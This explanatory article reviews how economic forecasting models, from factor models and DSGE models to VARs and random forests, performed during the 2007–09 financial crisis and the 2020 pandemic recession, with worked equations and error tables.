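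Lombardelli explains in *Lessons from recent OECD experience of macroeconomic forecasting* that OECD projections describe the most likely outcome under stated assumptions, so they leave out unlikely disasters. Some error in a crisis is therefore unavoidable. This can excuse errors in forecasts from 2007 more than in those made after Lehman's collapse, when a deep recession was no longer unlikely.

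### Expecting too quick a recovery

The economists Lansing and Pyle, quoted in Financial Advisor, found that the Fed's interest-rate committee consistently overpredicted the speed of the recovery that began in June 2009. The errors were less uniform in the first year or so. The committee cut its forecasts for 2009 only after the year had begun, and then cut them too far. The New York Fed staff's forecasts for 2010 were quite accurate, according to Potter, but growth in 2011 was disappointing.

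The models in Wieland and Wolters' comparison predicted the US recovery quite well from the first quarter of 2009, and in several cases their forecasts three quarters ahead were more accurate than those of professional forecasters. But the same models had wrongly predicted healthy growth in both of the preceding quarters. Like an autoregression, they tend to forecast a return to average growth after any bad quarter, so their success in 2009 is weak evidence that they can identify a turning point.

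Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) examines real-time forecasts that the New York Fed made with its own structural model in the years after the recession. The model's forecasts were about as accurate as private ones, and its GDP growth forecasts were considerably more accurate than the median forecast of the Fed's interest-rate committee.

One reason forecasters were optimistic about the US may be that they expected a recovery like earlier ones. In *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, Stock and Watson (2012) estimate that the trend growth rate of US GDP fell from 3.7% a year in 1965 to 2.5% in 2005, largely because women's participation in the labour force stopped rising and the workforce aged. They attribute nearly all of the slow recovery in output, and more than half of the slow recovery in employment, to this decline. In principle, a forecaster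 could have allowed for it in 2009. However, their estimate of the 2005 trend uses data up to 2011, including the recession itself, so the decline would have been harder to see at the time.

In Europe, the main problem was instead that the OECD repeatedly assumed the euro area's debt crisis would stabilise or ease, according to Pain and colleagues. Growth fell short of forecasts in countries where interest rates on government bonds exceeded those of safer countries by more than the OECD had assumed. Pain and colleagues find little evidence that the OECD underestimated the damage from governments' spending cuts and tax rises.

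### New relationships or larger shocks?

A model fitted before 2007 could have failed because the economy had started to work differently or because familiar kinds of shock had become much larger. Stock and Watson tried to tell these apart with a dynamic factor model of 200 quarterly US series. With the lags written out, it is

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t, \qquad F_t = \Phi_1 F_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_4 F_{t-4} + \eta_t$$

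where $X_t$ contains the 200 series, measured as deviations from their trends, and $F_t$ contains six common factors. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings, which give the effect of each factor on each series, and $e_t$ is the part of each series that the factors do not explain. The second equation is a VAR for the factors, and $\eta_t$ contains the shocks to them.

They estimated the loadings on data from 1959 to the third quarter of 2007 and then held them fixed. For the following 15 quarters they calculated the six factors with the old formula, as weighted averages of the new data, and multiplied them by the old loadings to get a predicted value for every series. This is what a forecaster in 2007 could have predicted if someone had revealed the future values of the six factors and nothing else. If the crisis had brought a new factor, or changed the effects of the old ones, the predictions would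 have become worse. They measured the fit of each series by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (X_t - \hat{X}_t)^2}{\sum_t X_t^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming that the series stays on its trend. It can also be negative. The table compares the fit over the whole earlier period with the fit in the 15 quarters after the start of four recessions.

| Series | 1959–2007 | From late 1973 | From mid-1981 | From early 2001 | From late 2007 |
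|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Industrial production | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Employment | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Housing starts | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Fed's policy interest rate | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −1.51 |

For most measures of activity, the old relationships fitted the new recession about as well as they had fitted earlier recessions. The fit for GDP was at the low end because the model missed some quarter-to-quarter movements, but it tracked four-quarter growth closely. The interest rate was the clear exception. The model is linear, so it predicted rates below zero, which the Fed did not set.

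Two formal tests support this reading. The first tests for changes in the loadings after 2007. At the 5% significance level, it detects changes in 12% of the series when the comparison period begins in 1984, and in 15% when it begins in 1959. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some relationships probably changed, but most of these involve commodity prices, the duration of unemployment and the money supply. The second tests for a missing factor, which would make the unexplained parts $e_t$ of many series move together, and finds that they moved together no more than usual.

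In the last quarter of 2008, the shocks to the common components of housing starts, share-price volatility and the gap between interbank and Treasury interest rates were each about eight standard deviations. If shocks were normally distributed, shocks this large would almost never occur. Stock and Watson conclude that the recession resulted from larger versions of shocks seen before, and that the economy responded to them in the usual way.

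They acknowledge that 15 quarters may be too few to detect a change. Their method also cannot identify a new kind of shock if its effects resemble those of old ones. Lehman's failure was new, but they claim only that its effects on the wider economy followed a familiar pattern. The factors also come from data for the same quarter as the series they explain, so the good fit shows that the usual relationships between variables held, but not that anyone could have forecast those variables.

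A model fitted to earlier data could therefore estimate almost correctly how much employment falls after a credit collapse without predicting the collapse itself. Stock and Watson find that, given the factors up to the previous quarter, the surprises in output and employment during the worst quarters were mostly within the normal range. This suggests that a forecaster who reacted quickly to financial data could have predicted much of the fall one quarter ahead, although Stock and Watson estimated their factor VAR on data that include the crisis.

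The same model could still be badly wrong about the range of possible outcomes. The standard deviation of four-quarter GDP growth was 2.6 percentage points from 1959 to 1983 and 1.6 from 1984 to 2004. *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012) examines how far the calm of the later period made the recession look nearly impossible. Accounting for the earlier volatility would have helped only partly. Forecast errors from 1986 to 2006 implied a 70% interval of plus or minus 1.3 points for the New York Fed's October 2007 forecast. Widening it in proportion to the earlier volatility gives plus or minus 2.1 points or so, still far less than the actual error of 5.9.

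### What structural models gained from credit spreads

If the economy responded normally to abnormal financial shocks, a model that includes financial conditions should have forecast better than one without them. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (2012), Del Negro and Schorfheide tested this with three versions of a widely used structural model by Smets and Wouters.

The basic version uses eight quarterly series, including GDP, wages, investment and the Fed's interest rate, but no measure of financial stress. The second version adds financial frictions, which make borrowing more expensive for companies with weak balance sheets. It also uses data on the credit spread between medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds. The third version has the same equations as the second, but the forecaster also enters the average credit spread and Fed interest rate for the quarter that has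 just ended. These are available immediately, several weeks before the GDP figure.

Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide describe the forecasts at three dates, all made with real-time data:

| Forecast date | Basic version | With frictions and spread | With the latest quarter's spread | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Growth barely above zero in early 2008 | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker, with a chance of negative growth above 25% | At least 0.5% a quarter |
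| July 2008 | Weak 2008, rebound in 2009 | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound | Weak 2008, rebound in 2009 |
| January 2009 | Rebound | No rebound, but no steep fall in late 2008 | Steep fall in late 2008 | Steep fall in late 2008 |

The last row separates the effect of the equations from the effect of the data, because the second and third versions differ only in the information the forecaster had. Only the third predicted the steep fall. The second used data up to the third quarter of 2008, and Lehman was bankrupt for only 16 of that quarter's 92 days. Even a jump of 3 percentage points in the credit spread on the day of the bankruptcy would have raised the quarterly average by only about 0.5 points.

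Nearly all of the improvement in the January 2009 forecast of the recession's depth came from data on the spreads. That forecast was also a nowcast, because the quarter it got right was already over. In July 2008, when foresight would have been most useful, none of the versions predicted the collapse. The two with frictions gave it a higher probability, however, and the outcome fell just outside their 90% forecast intervals.

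The spread data would have been useless without equations linking credit to spending, which the basic version lacks. The frictions also improved forecasts of the recovery, for which knowledge of the latest quarter mattered less. In July 2008, the basic version and the Blue Chip panel forecast a strong rebound in 2009, but neither of the two versions with frictions did.

*Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) also shows that a standard model with financial frictions, available before the crisis, predicts a sharp contraction once it takes into account the rise in financial stress in the last quarter of 2008. Here again, the model predicts the fall in output after the financial shock is known, but does not foresee the shock itself.

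Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of model. Economists had developed models of financial frictions years earlier, but few used them for forecasting, and Del Negro and Schorfheide chose one after it was clear that credit had been central to the recession. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide partly answered this objection by combining the forecasts of models with and without frictions, weighting each by its recent performance. In real time, the weight on the model with frictions rose before Lehman's collapse. That weight was well above zero even in calm periods, but the model was clearly superior only in periods of financial distress, which may explain why forecasters had neglected it.

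In *Did Financial Factors matter during the Great Recession?*, Paccagnini also tested financial data in a less theoretical model, a VAR for US industrial production, inflation and the short-term interest rate. Adding financial factors improved the forecasts at short and medium horizons, and adding factors from other macroeconomic data improved them at longer ones.

### Did nonlinear models do better?

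The models so far are mostly linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. If economies behave differently in recessions, a nonlinear model might have predicted this one better. Ferrara, Marcellino and Mogliani (2012), in *Macroeconomic forecasting during the Great Recession*, tested five nonlinear versions of an autoregression. The simplest is the threshold model, which switches between two sets of coefficients:

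$$y_{t+h} = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 + \beta_1 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h} & \text{if } z_{t-d} > c \\ \alpha_2 + \beta_2 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h} & \text{if } z_{t-d} \le c \end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ contains recent values of the variable, $h$ is the horizon, and $z_{t-d}$ is an earlier value or change of the same variable. For example, if $c$ is zero growth, the model uses one equation after an increase in output and the other after a decrease. Two smooth-transition models shift gradually between two sets of coefficients. In a Markov-switching model, an unobserved regime determines the coefficients, and the model estimates the probability of each regime from the data. In the fifth model, the coefficients change slightly every quarter.

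The researchers applied these models to 383 series from 19 countries, including the US, Japan, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. The series cover 23 variables, from GDP and exports to share prices. They refitted the models each quarter on a moving window of data and used an ordinary autoregression as the benchmark for the RMSE ratios.

| | One quarter ahead, 2004–06 | One quarter ahead, 2007–09 | Four quarters ahead, 2004–06 | Four quarters ahead, 2007–09 |
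|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Median ratio | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Share of ratios below 1 | 44% | 43% | 43% | 42% |
| Significant wins per 100 significant losses | 84 | 64 | 94 | 63 |

The nonlinear models forecast slightly worse than the benchmark on average, and they did no better during the recession. They beat the benchmark about as often as before, and their significant wins became rarer relative to their significant losses. These averages probably overstate their accuracy, because the researchers dropped the worst 5% of the error ratios to remove nonsensical forecasts. Individual results varied widely, with ratios for forecasts one quarter ahead in 2007–09 ranging from 0.38 at best to 2.53 at worst. With more than 1,800 comparisons based on 12 quarters each, some large gains would arise by chance, but the models did systematically better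 for interest rates, prices and Japan. The model with drifting coefficients was the best of the five.

In the published version, Marcellino, Ferrara and Mogliani (2015) call the gains from nonlinear models generally limited. They say the results fit a sequence of unusually large shocks better than an increase in nonlinearity, which agrees with Stock and Watson's conclusion. However, all five models predict a series only from its own past. A threshold model of GDP can switch to its recession equation only after growth has fallen, and there are few past recessions from which to estimate that equation. The test therefore doesn't show whether nonlinear models that include credit or house prices would have done better.

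## What did the pandemic recession of 2020 do to forecasting models?

No forecasting model fitted to past data predicted the collapse of output in the spring of 2020. Some models then gave absurd forecasts after economists refitted them to data that included the collapse.

### Missing the fall

In mid-February 2020, professional forecasters were more optimistic about the US economy than they had been three months earlier. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the median forecast for the second quarter was growth at an annual rate of 2.1%, unemployment of 3.5% and 168,600 new jobs a month. The panel put the probability of a fall in output that quarter at 14.9%, down from 20.8% in the previous survey. Output fell in the second quarter at an annual rate of 31.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product (Third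 Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020). In April, payroll employment fell by about 15% and unemployment rose to almost 15%.

An annual rate is the change that would result if output kept falling at the same pace for a year. Within the quarter, output fell by 9.0%, while the February forecast implied a rise of 0.5%, an error of 9.5 percentage points. The New York Fed's error for the whole of 2008 was 5.9 points.

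Economic data could not have given much warning of the 2020 recession, because a virus caused it. Past pandemics were little help either. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, points out that only two had occurred since the Second World War, in 1957–58 and 1968–69, and that neither led to a lockdown. Even a model that included infection data would have had no past lockdown from which to estimate the effect on output.

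After the lockdowns began, professional forecasters adjusted much faster than models did. *Can the US Handle -26.5% GDP and 12% Unemployment* (Ogg, 2020) reports an early April survey of 45 forecasters by the National Association for Business Economics (NABE). Three weeks later, a Bayesian VAR run without judgemental adjustment predicted a much milder fall in GDP of 2.8% within the quarter, or about 11% at an annual rate (Schorfheide and Song, 2021, *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*). The table compares these forecasts with two later ones, from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) and from a second NABE panel described in AP's *Survey* (2020). All figures are for the second quarter of 2020, in percent.

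| Date of forecast | Forecaster | GDP growth, annual rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Survey of Professional Forecasters | +2.1 | 3.5 |
| Early April | NABE panel | −26.5 | 12 |
| End of April | Schorfheide and Song's VAR | −11 | 5.2 |
| Mid-May | Survey of Professional Forecasters | −32.2 | 16.1 |
| June | NABE panel | −33.5 | |
| Outcome | | −31.4 | 13.1 |

The VAR had more official data than the early April panel, but the panel knew that shops and factories had closed. The VAR's latest jobs and production figures were for March, when industrial production fell by 3.9% and unemployment rose to 4.4%. Both figures were bad but within the range of earlier recessions. First-quarter GDP fell by 1.3%, only about 1.5 times the usual standard deviation.

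### How one month can change a coefficient

The April figures caused a different problem, because a model fitted to them could forecast further large falls. Carriero and colleagues fitted a VAR with constant shock variances to monthly data up to April and used it to forecast payroll employment. The median forecast was growth at an annual rate of −136% in May and between −64% and −124% over the next few months. These rates are monthly logarithmic changes multiplied by twelve, so they can go below −100%. The May forecast corresponds to a fall of about 11% in one month, but employment rose.

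A small example shows how a single observation can do this. Take an autoregression with one lag and no constant. The least-squares estimate of its coefficient is

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\sum_t y_t\, y_{t-1}}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2}$$

Suppose a researcher has 700 months of employment growth, measured as deviations from the average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The denominator is 700 × 0.04 = 28. If the numerator is 14, the coefficient is 0.5. One more pair of months, with growth of −1 in March and −15 in April, adds 15 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the coefficient becomes 29/29 = 1. The forecast for May changes from −7.5 to −15. Because a shock never fades when the coefficient is 1, the model also predicts −15 for every later month.

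April has this much influence because least squares minimises the sum of squared errors. With the old coefficient, April's squared error is 14.5² = 210, while those of the other 700 months add up to 21. If employment then grows by 2 in May, the April–May pair adds −30 to the numerator and 225 to the denominator, and the coefficient falls to roughly zero. Within two months, the estimates have gone from implying that shocks are moderately persistent to implying that they are permanent, and then that they disappear after a month.

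Carriero and colleagues' VAR has 193 coefficients per equation, so extreme data can distort it in many more ways. They re-estimated the coefficients month by month from January 2020. In the VAR with constant variances, some coefficients moved a lot, especially for measures of economic activity. The coefficients hardly moved in versions with stochastic volatility, which give less weight to months with unusually large shocks. One of these versions predicted payroll growth of −17.8% for May, again at an annual rate.

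Protecting the coefficients solves only part of the problem, because the forecast also depends on the latest data. In the example, the old coefficient of 0.5 still gives a forecast of −7.5 for May, but the outcome is +2.

### Leaving the pandemic months out

Schorfheide and Song had built their VAR years earlier and deliberately left it almost unchanged. It has eleven variables. Eight are monthly, such as unemployment, hours worked, industrial production and share prices, and three are quarterly: GDP, investment and government spending. To combine them, the model assumes that GDP has a value every month, even though nobody observes it. The published quarterly figure is the average of the three hidden monthly values:

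$$\text{GDP}_{Q2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(x_{\text{April}} + x_{\text{May}} + x_{\text{June}}\right)$$

All eleven variables then follow an ordinary monthly VAR with six lags. An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the hidden values from the monthly data. Suppose that when industrial production was 1% lower than expected, GDP was typically 0.4% lower than expected in the same month. If production in April is 10% lower than expected, the filter lowers its estimate of April GDP by 4%, and the VAR carries part of this reduction into May and June. The average of the three months is the nowcast for the quarter. When the official GDP figure appears, the filter revises the monthly values so that their average matches it.

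The one change was to estimate the coefficients on data from 1964 to January 2020 only. The model still used later data as the starting point for its forecasts. Schorfheide and Song reasoned that if the pandemic was an enormous shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before, including the pandemic data would only distort the coefficients. If the pandemic had changed how the economy worked, the new data should count for more than the old, but a few months of data were far too few to estimate so many coefficients.

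Excluding the pandemic months made the forecasts less extreme, but still inaccurate. At the end of May, the model estimated on all the data predicted that GDP at the end of 2020 would be more than 40% below its level a year earlier. With the January coefficients, the predicted fall was about 20%. That forecast also kept GDP 15% to 20% below its old level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13%. Actual GDP was about 3.5% below its pre-pandemic level by the third quarter of 2020, and by the end of the forecast period it had fully recovered and unemployment was below 6%. The forecasts were so pessimistic because past shocks to the level of output had been very persistent, and the model treated the lockdown as another such shock.

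From July the forecasts were much better. The model predicted GDP and industrial production accurately over the following year, and more accurately than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose July forecasts were about 3% to 5% lower. Its July unemployment forecast was still too high. In October and December, the model and the survey both predicted that inflation would stay around 2% throughout 2021, but it rose.

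This is a stricter test than most in the literature, because Schorfheide and Song published the forecasts online each month before the outcomes were known. It is also small, with seventeen monthly forecasts and only six surveys, so they compared the forecasts by eye instead of calculating average errors. By July the model's data also included figures showing that the recovery had begun. Like the models that predicted the US recovery of 2009, it did well after the turning point had passed.

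For later work, Schorfheide and Song recommend excluding only March to June 2020 from the estimation sample. By 2021, doing so gave nearly the same point forecasts as ending the sample in January 2020 or including every month. The choice still affected the width of the forecast intervals. Alternatives such as rescaling the pandemic shocks or adjusting stochastic volatility for outliers also matter most for interval width.

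### Treating the virus as an outside influence

Ng objects that estimating a model only on data from before the pandemic cannot work indefinitely. She also disagrees about what the extreme months were. In her view COVID-19 was a health event with economic consequences, so a VAR with two variables now had three kinds of shock, and ordinary estimation would confuse them. She therefore keeps the pandemic months and adds data on the virus:

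$$Y_t = \alpha + \delta d_t + A_1 Y_{t-1} + \dots + A_6 Y_{t-6} + \beta_0 v_t + \beta_1 v_{t-1} + \dots + u_t$$

Here $Y_t$ contains unemployment and industrial production, $u_t$ contains the economic shocks, and $d_t$ is 1 from March 2020 and 0 before. $v_t$ is the logarithmic growth of US hospital admissions, positive tests or deaths. Recorded positive tests rose from 16 in February 2020 to 196,830 in March, so $v_t$ was 9.4 in March, then 1.5 in April and −0.2 in May.

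Ng first estimated the VAR on data up to 2019. After a shock to unemployment, the effects on both variables built up gradually and peaked after eight months. When she added the 2020 data without adjustment, the estimated effects became larger and the gradual build-up disappeared. Adding the virus terms nearly restored the original pattern. The estimated unemployment shock in April 2020 shrank from 9.62 to 0.25 on the same scale, because the virus terms now accounted for most of the jump.

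She then made the virus a third variable in the VAR, so that the economy could also influence infections. The results barely changed, which supports treating the virus as an outside influence. A virus shock had much larger effects than an ordinary economic shock, but unemployment returned to normal after about a year, and the effect on industrial production was statistically significant for only two months. These short-lived effects would explain why Schorfheide and Song's model, which had no separate virus shock, forecast such long-lasting damage.

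The same approach can correct for the pandemic in a dynamic factor model. Without adjustment, the factor that tracks real activity was 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in 2008. The usual method of removing outliers reduced this only to 13. After Ng removed the estimated effects of the virus from each series, the factors explained about the same share of the variation as before the pandemic.

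The evidence for this method is weaker than the close match with the old results suggests. The virus terms are zero until March 2020, so Ng had to estimate their effects from ten months of data. Each equation has three virus terms and a new constant, which together can fit much of what happened in those months whether or not the virus caused it. She also tested whether the old relationships reappeared, not whether forecasts improved. To forecast with such a model, an economist would first have to predict infections, and their effect on the economy changed quickly. December 2020 had seven times as many recorded cases as April, but output did not collapse again. Ng's measure partly allows for this because it uses the growth of cases rather than their number.

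### Nowcasts and high-frequency data

By mid-May, professional forecasters were predicting second-quarter GDP growth accurately. Their forecast of −32.2% was within one percentage point of both the first official estimate of −32.9% and the later estimate of −31.4%. They were less accurate on unemployment, overestimating it by three percentage points.

Models did worse with the same kind of monthly data. The first version of the VAR paper, Schorfheide and Song (2020), reports a forecast made on 30 June, when figures for April and May were available. Industrial production had fallen by about 18% since the start of the year, and the model predicted that GDP would be 15% lower by the end of the second quarter. GDP actually fell by about 10.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2020) is another nowcast made without subjective adjustments,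 so it too could reflect the lockdowns only as they appeared in published figures.

Many forecasters turned to daily or weekly data. The New York Fed's Weekly Economic Index, for example, combines ten such series, including retail sales, claims for unemployment benefits, steel production and electricity output. Adding it to standard models did not consistently improve their forecasts. The table shows average errors, in percent, for US sales of cars and light trucks from February 2020. The models are autoregressions fitted separately for each horizon, with and without factors from 181 monthly economic series.

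| Months ahead | Autoregression | With weekly index | With factors | With factors and weekly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 22.9 | 29.1 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 23.9 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| 12 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 20.1 |

The index made these forecasts worse at every horizon from one to twelve months. For the production of computers and similar equipment, over a period that also includes 2019, the index slightly reduced the autoregression's errors at most horizons up to five months but doubled them a year ahead.

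One likely reason is that the index starts only in 2008, so forecasters had few years of data and a single earlier recession with which to estimate its effect. Payment-card and phone-location data have an even shorter history. They could show that people had stopped shopping and travelling, but they covered almost no past downturns that forecasters could use to estimate how much GDP falls when card spending falls by a third.

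The car-sales test also gave every model complete data for the current month, including later revisions. Forecasters in March 2020 had to wait weeks for such figures, and weekly data are useful mainly because they arrive sooner. The test is therefore good evidence that the index did not help predict sales months ahead, but weak evidence about its value for nowcasts in the first weeks of a lockdown.

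### Missing the rebound

Output grew at an annual rate of 33.4% in the third quarter. Because this growth started from a lower level, GDP was still about 2.2% lower than in the first quarter, but the growth was far faster than forecasters had expected. In May the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted 10.6%, and its panel put the chance that output would fall again at 43.8%. In June the panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2020) expected growth at an annual rate of 9.6% in the second half of the year. Even in mid-August, halfway through the quarter, the median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) was only 19.1%.

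The August forecast was about three percentage points too low, a large error for a forecast of the quarter already under way. Judgement had helped forecasters recognise the collapse before it appeared in the data, but it was less useful for predicting how quickly spending would return when businesses reopened. Government support made this harder. Ng's estimates of real activity jump in June, which she thinks the relief package probably caused.

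Accuracy also depended on how a model produced its longer-range forecasts. A standard autoregressive model predicts one month ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next month, and so on. For car sales, its average error eight months ahead was 25.0%, compared with 13.9% for an autoregression fitted directly to that horizon. The direct method was better at all horizons beyond three months. When the latest month is extreme, the step-by-step method can carry that month's effect through every later forecast.

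### Economies with thinner data

An extreme observation distorts a model's estimates more when the data cover fewer years. With 100 months of data instead of 700, the earlier example would have a numerator of 2 and a denominator of 4. The coefficient would still be 0.5, but adding March and April would raise it to 17/5 = 3.4. The forecast for May would then be −51, and each later forecast would be 3.4 times the one before. A strong prior or a long data series limits this effect, but many developing countries lack long series.

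*Forecasting developing Asian economies during normal times and large external shocks* (2021), an OECD Development Centre working paper, argues that structural models, the standard tool, are not enough for shocks such as COVID-19 or major natural disasters. It recommends supplementing them with less theoretical models and forecasts based directly on indicators. Structural models usually assume that households and firms have rational expectations, meaning they make the best possible use of what they know about how the economy works. The paper warns that a large shock may force forecasters to abandon this assumption.

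It lists three further difficulties in developing Asia: measuring potential output, modelling how credit affects the economy, and using big data. Potential output, the level an economy can sustain, is especially hard to estimate in a lockdown. A closed hotel may reopen at full capacity or go bankrupt, and a forecaster needs to know which in order to predict the recovery.

The paper also suggests using natural disasters as a proxy for other large shocks. Disasters would give forecasters more cases than pandemics do, and a flood or an earthquake can stop production as suddenly as a lockdown. However, most disasters hit one country or region while its trading partners continue to buy its exports, so a model based on them would probably underestimate the effect of a pandemic that closes many economies at once.

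## Do machine learning models forecast crises better than simpler models?

Machine learning models have forecast some crisis months better than simple models and others far worse. Studies disagree partly because a few extreme quarters can determine which model scores best over twenty years. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how each method forecasts when economic conditions fall outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

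### How a few quarters decide a ranking

The New York Fed's weekly nowcast of US GDP growth illustrates the scoring problem, although it uses a dynamic factor model, not machine learning. In *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, Siliverstovs (2021) examined the nowcasts for 74 quarters, from early 2002 to mid-2020. The bank has published them live since 2016 and reconstructed the earlier ones from the data available at the time. Each quarter has 21 nowcasts, starting 20 weeks before the first official GDP figure and ending in the week of its release. The benchmark is the average growth rate since 1970, which does not use current news.

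The table shows how far the model's mean squared error was above or below the benchmark's. A negative number means the model was more accurate.

| Quarters scored | Number of quarters | 20 weeks before release | 10 weeks before | Week of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 65 | +72% | +28% | −2% |
| Financial crisis | 7 | −23% | −73% | −92% |
| All quarters to the end of 2019 | 72 | +17% | −31% | −55% |
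| All quarters to mid-2020 | 74 | −5% | −82% | −69% |

Up to 2019, the model appears to have beaten the historical average by 31% ten weeks before the release. The whole advantage came from the seven quarters of the financial crisis. In the other 65 quarters, which were expansions, the model's average error was larger than that of the historical average until about four weeks before the release, when it caught up.

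At 20 weeks, a single quarter reverses the ranking of the model and the benchmark. Up to the end of 2019, the model's squared errors added up to about 58 more than the benchmark's. With the first two quarters of 2020 included, they added up to about 86 less, a reversal Siliverstovs traces to the second quarter. The model's nowcasts from early March gave no sign of a severe recession, and the published errors imply that the model and the benchmark both missed the outcome by more than 30 percentage points at an annual rate. The model's miss was slightly smaller, and squaring such large errors turned that small difference into one larger than the combined difference of the previous 72 quarters.

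Siliverstovs uses two tools to reveal this kind of influence. One is a running total, over time, of the difference between the two models' squared errors. If one model is consistently better, the total moves steadily in one direction, whereas a sudden jump shows that one quarter is responsible. For the other, he sorts the quarters by the size of this difference, smallest first, and recalculates the relative error each time he adds a quarter:

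$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{1,j_i}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{2,j_i}^2} - 1$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the two models, and $j_1$ is the quarter in which their squared errors were closest. Suppose the complex model has a squared error of 1.2 in each of nine calm quarters and the benchmark has 1.0. In the tenth quarter, a crisis, the complex model has a squared error of 10 and the benchmark has 30. After nine quarters, $R$ is 10.8/9 − 1, or +20%. After the tenth it is 20.8/39 − 1, or −47%. The sequence shows that the complex model's large advantage depends on one quarter, which a reader couldn't tell from the final figure alone. For the New York nowcasts, Siliverstovs sorted the quarters separately within the expansions, the financial crisis and the pandemic.

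The same distortion can affect the choice of benchmark. An autoregression with two lags was more accurate than the historical average over the whole period, but in expansions its mean squared error was up to 19% higher. The historical average is therefore the harder benchmark to beat in most quarters.

In a similar exercise for the euro area, Siliverstovs used a dynamic factor model with five monthly indicators, including industrial production and exports. From 2006 to 2019, the model's mean squared error was 61% lower than the historical average's overall, but 33% higher in expansions. When he added the first three quarters of 2020, the historical average's mean squared error was 371 times as large in recessions as in expansions, so expansions had almost no effect on the overall score.

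The crisis gains can still be useful, because a central bank might accept somewhat worse forecasts in calm years in return for a much better nowcast in a collapse. But scoring only the recessions would be misleading, because a model that always predicted a fall of 5% would do well in them. A forecaster needs scores for both calm periods and recessions, and some way to tell in real time which kind of quarter is coming.

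More data did not always improve nowcasts in a crisis. For the second quarter of 2020, the New York Fed's nowcasts were most accurate between 7 and 12 weeks before the release. They then rose, and the last one was too high by as much as 18 percentage points, probably because figures for May and June showed growth resuming while average output over the quarter was still very low.

### Switching models when growth is low

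If complex models help mainly in bad times, a forecaster could use one only when growth is weak. Kim, Kim and Swanson (2022), in *Mixing mixed frequency and diffusion indices in good times and in bad*, tested such a rule on US data:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \begin{cases} \text{forecast from an autoregression} & \text{if } g_t > \tau_t \\ \text{forecast from a larger model} & \text{if } g_t \le \tau_t \end{cases}$$

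Here $g_t$ is the latest GDP growth rate. In the main versions, the threshold $\tau_t$ is average growth over either all past data or a moving window. If average growth has been 3% and the latest figure is 2%, the forecaster uses the larger model even though the economy is not in recession. The larger models add factors from 143 monthly series, an index that combines daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly data, or both.

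The rule reduced the mean squared error of GDP growth forecasts for 1987–2012 by 10–35%, depending on the period. The gains during the 2007–09 recession were three times those over the full period. Kim and colleagues conclude that an autoregression is adequate when growth is high and that extra data help when it is low. The rule also improved inflation forecasts, and again it worked better with GDP growth as the trigger than with inflation.

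The paper presents this as evidence for machine learning, but its larger models are linear regressions on a few indexes. The results therefore show that additional data helps in a downturn, but provide little evidence about nonlinear methods such as forests or neural networks. The test used revised data and included only one severe recession. It also compared 37 sets of indicators, so the best results partly reflect selection after the fact.

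Like the threshold models tested on the financial crisis, the rule can switch only after growth has slowed, so a forecaster may still be using the autoregression when a sudden collapse begins.

### Why regression trees cannot forecast a record fall

A plain random forest cannot predict a fall deeper than the worst one in its data, and in practice its limit is tighter than that. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues required every final group of a tree, known as a leaf, to contain at least three observations. Suppose the worst leaf contains quarters with growth of −2.0%, −1.0% and −0.6%. The tree's forecast for any quarter that falls into this leaf is their average:

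$$\frac{-2.0 - 1.0 - 0.6}{3} = -1.2$$

This tree cannot produce a lower forecast, whatever the values of share prices, orders and unemployment. A quarter in which orders fall by 50% goes in the same leaf as one in which they fall by 10%.

Averaging over many trees makes the forecast even milder, because some trees are trained on samples that leave out the worst quarter. If 300 of 500 trees predict −1.2% and the 200 trained without that quarter predict −0.7%, the forest predicts −1.0%.

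Boosted trees can forecast slightly beyond the range of past outcomes because they add together the predictions of many trees. If one tree captures the effect of falling share prices and another the effect of falling orders, and the two have never fallen together, their combined effect can produce a forecast more extreme than any past outcome, though each separate effect is still limited.

A linear model has no such limit. If its forecast is half of the previous month's growth, it will forecast −5% after a fall of 10%, even if the data contain no similar fall. This extrapolation is useful if the relationship still holds at −10%, but that can't be checked without data on similar falls.

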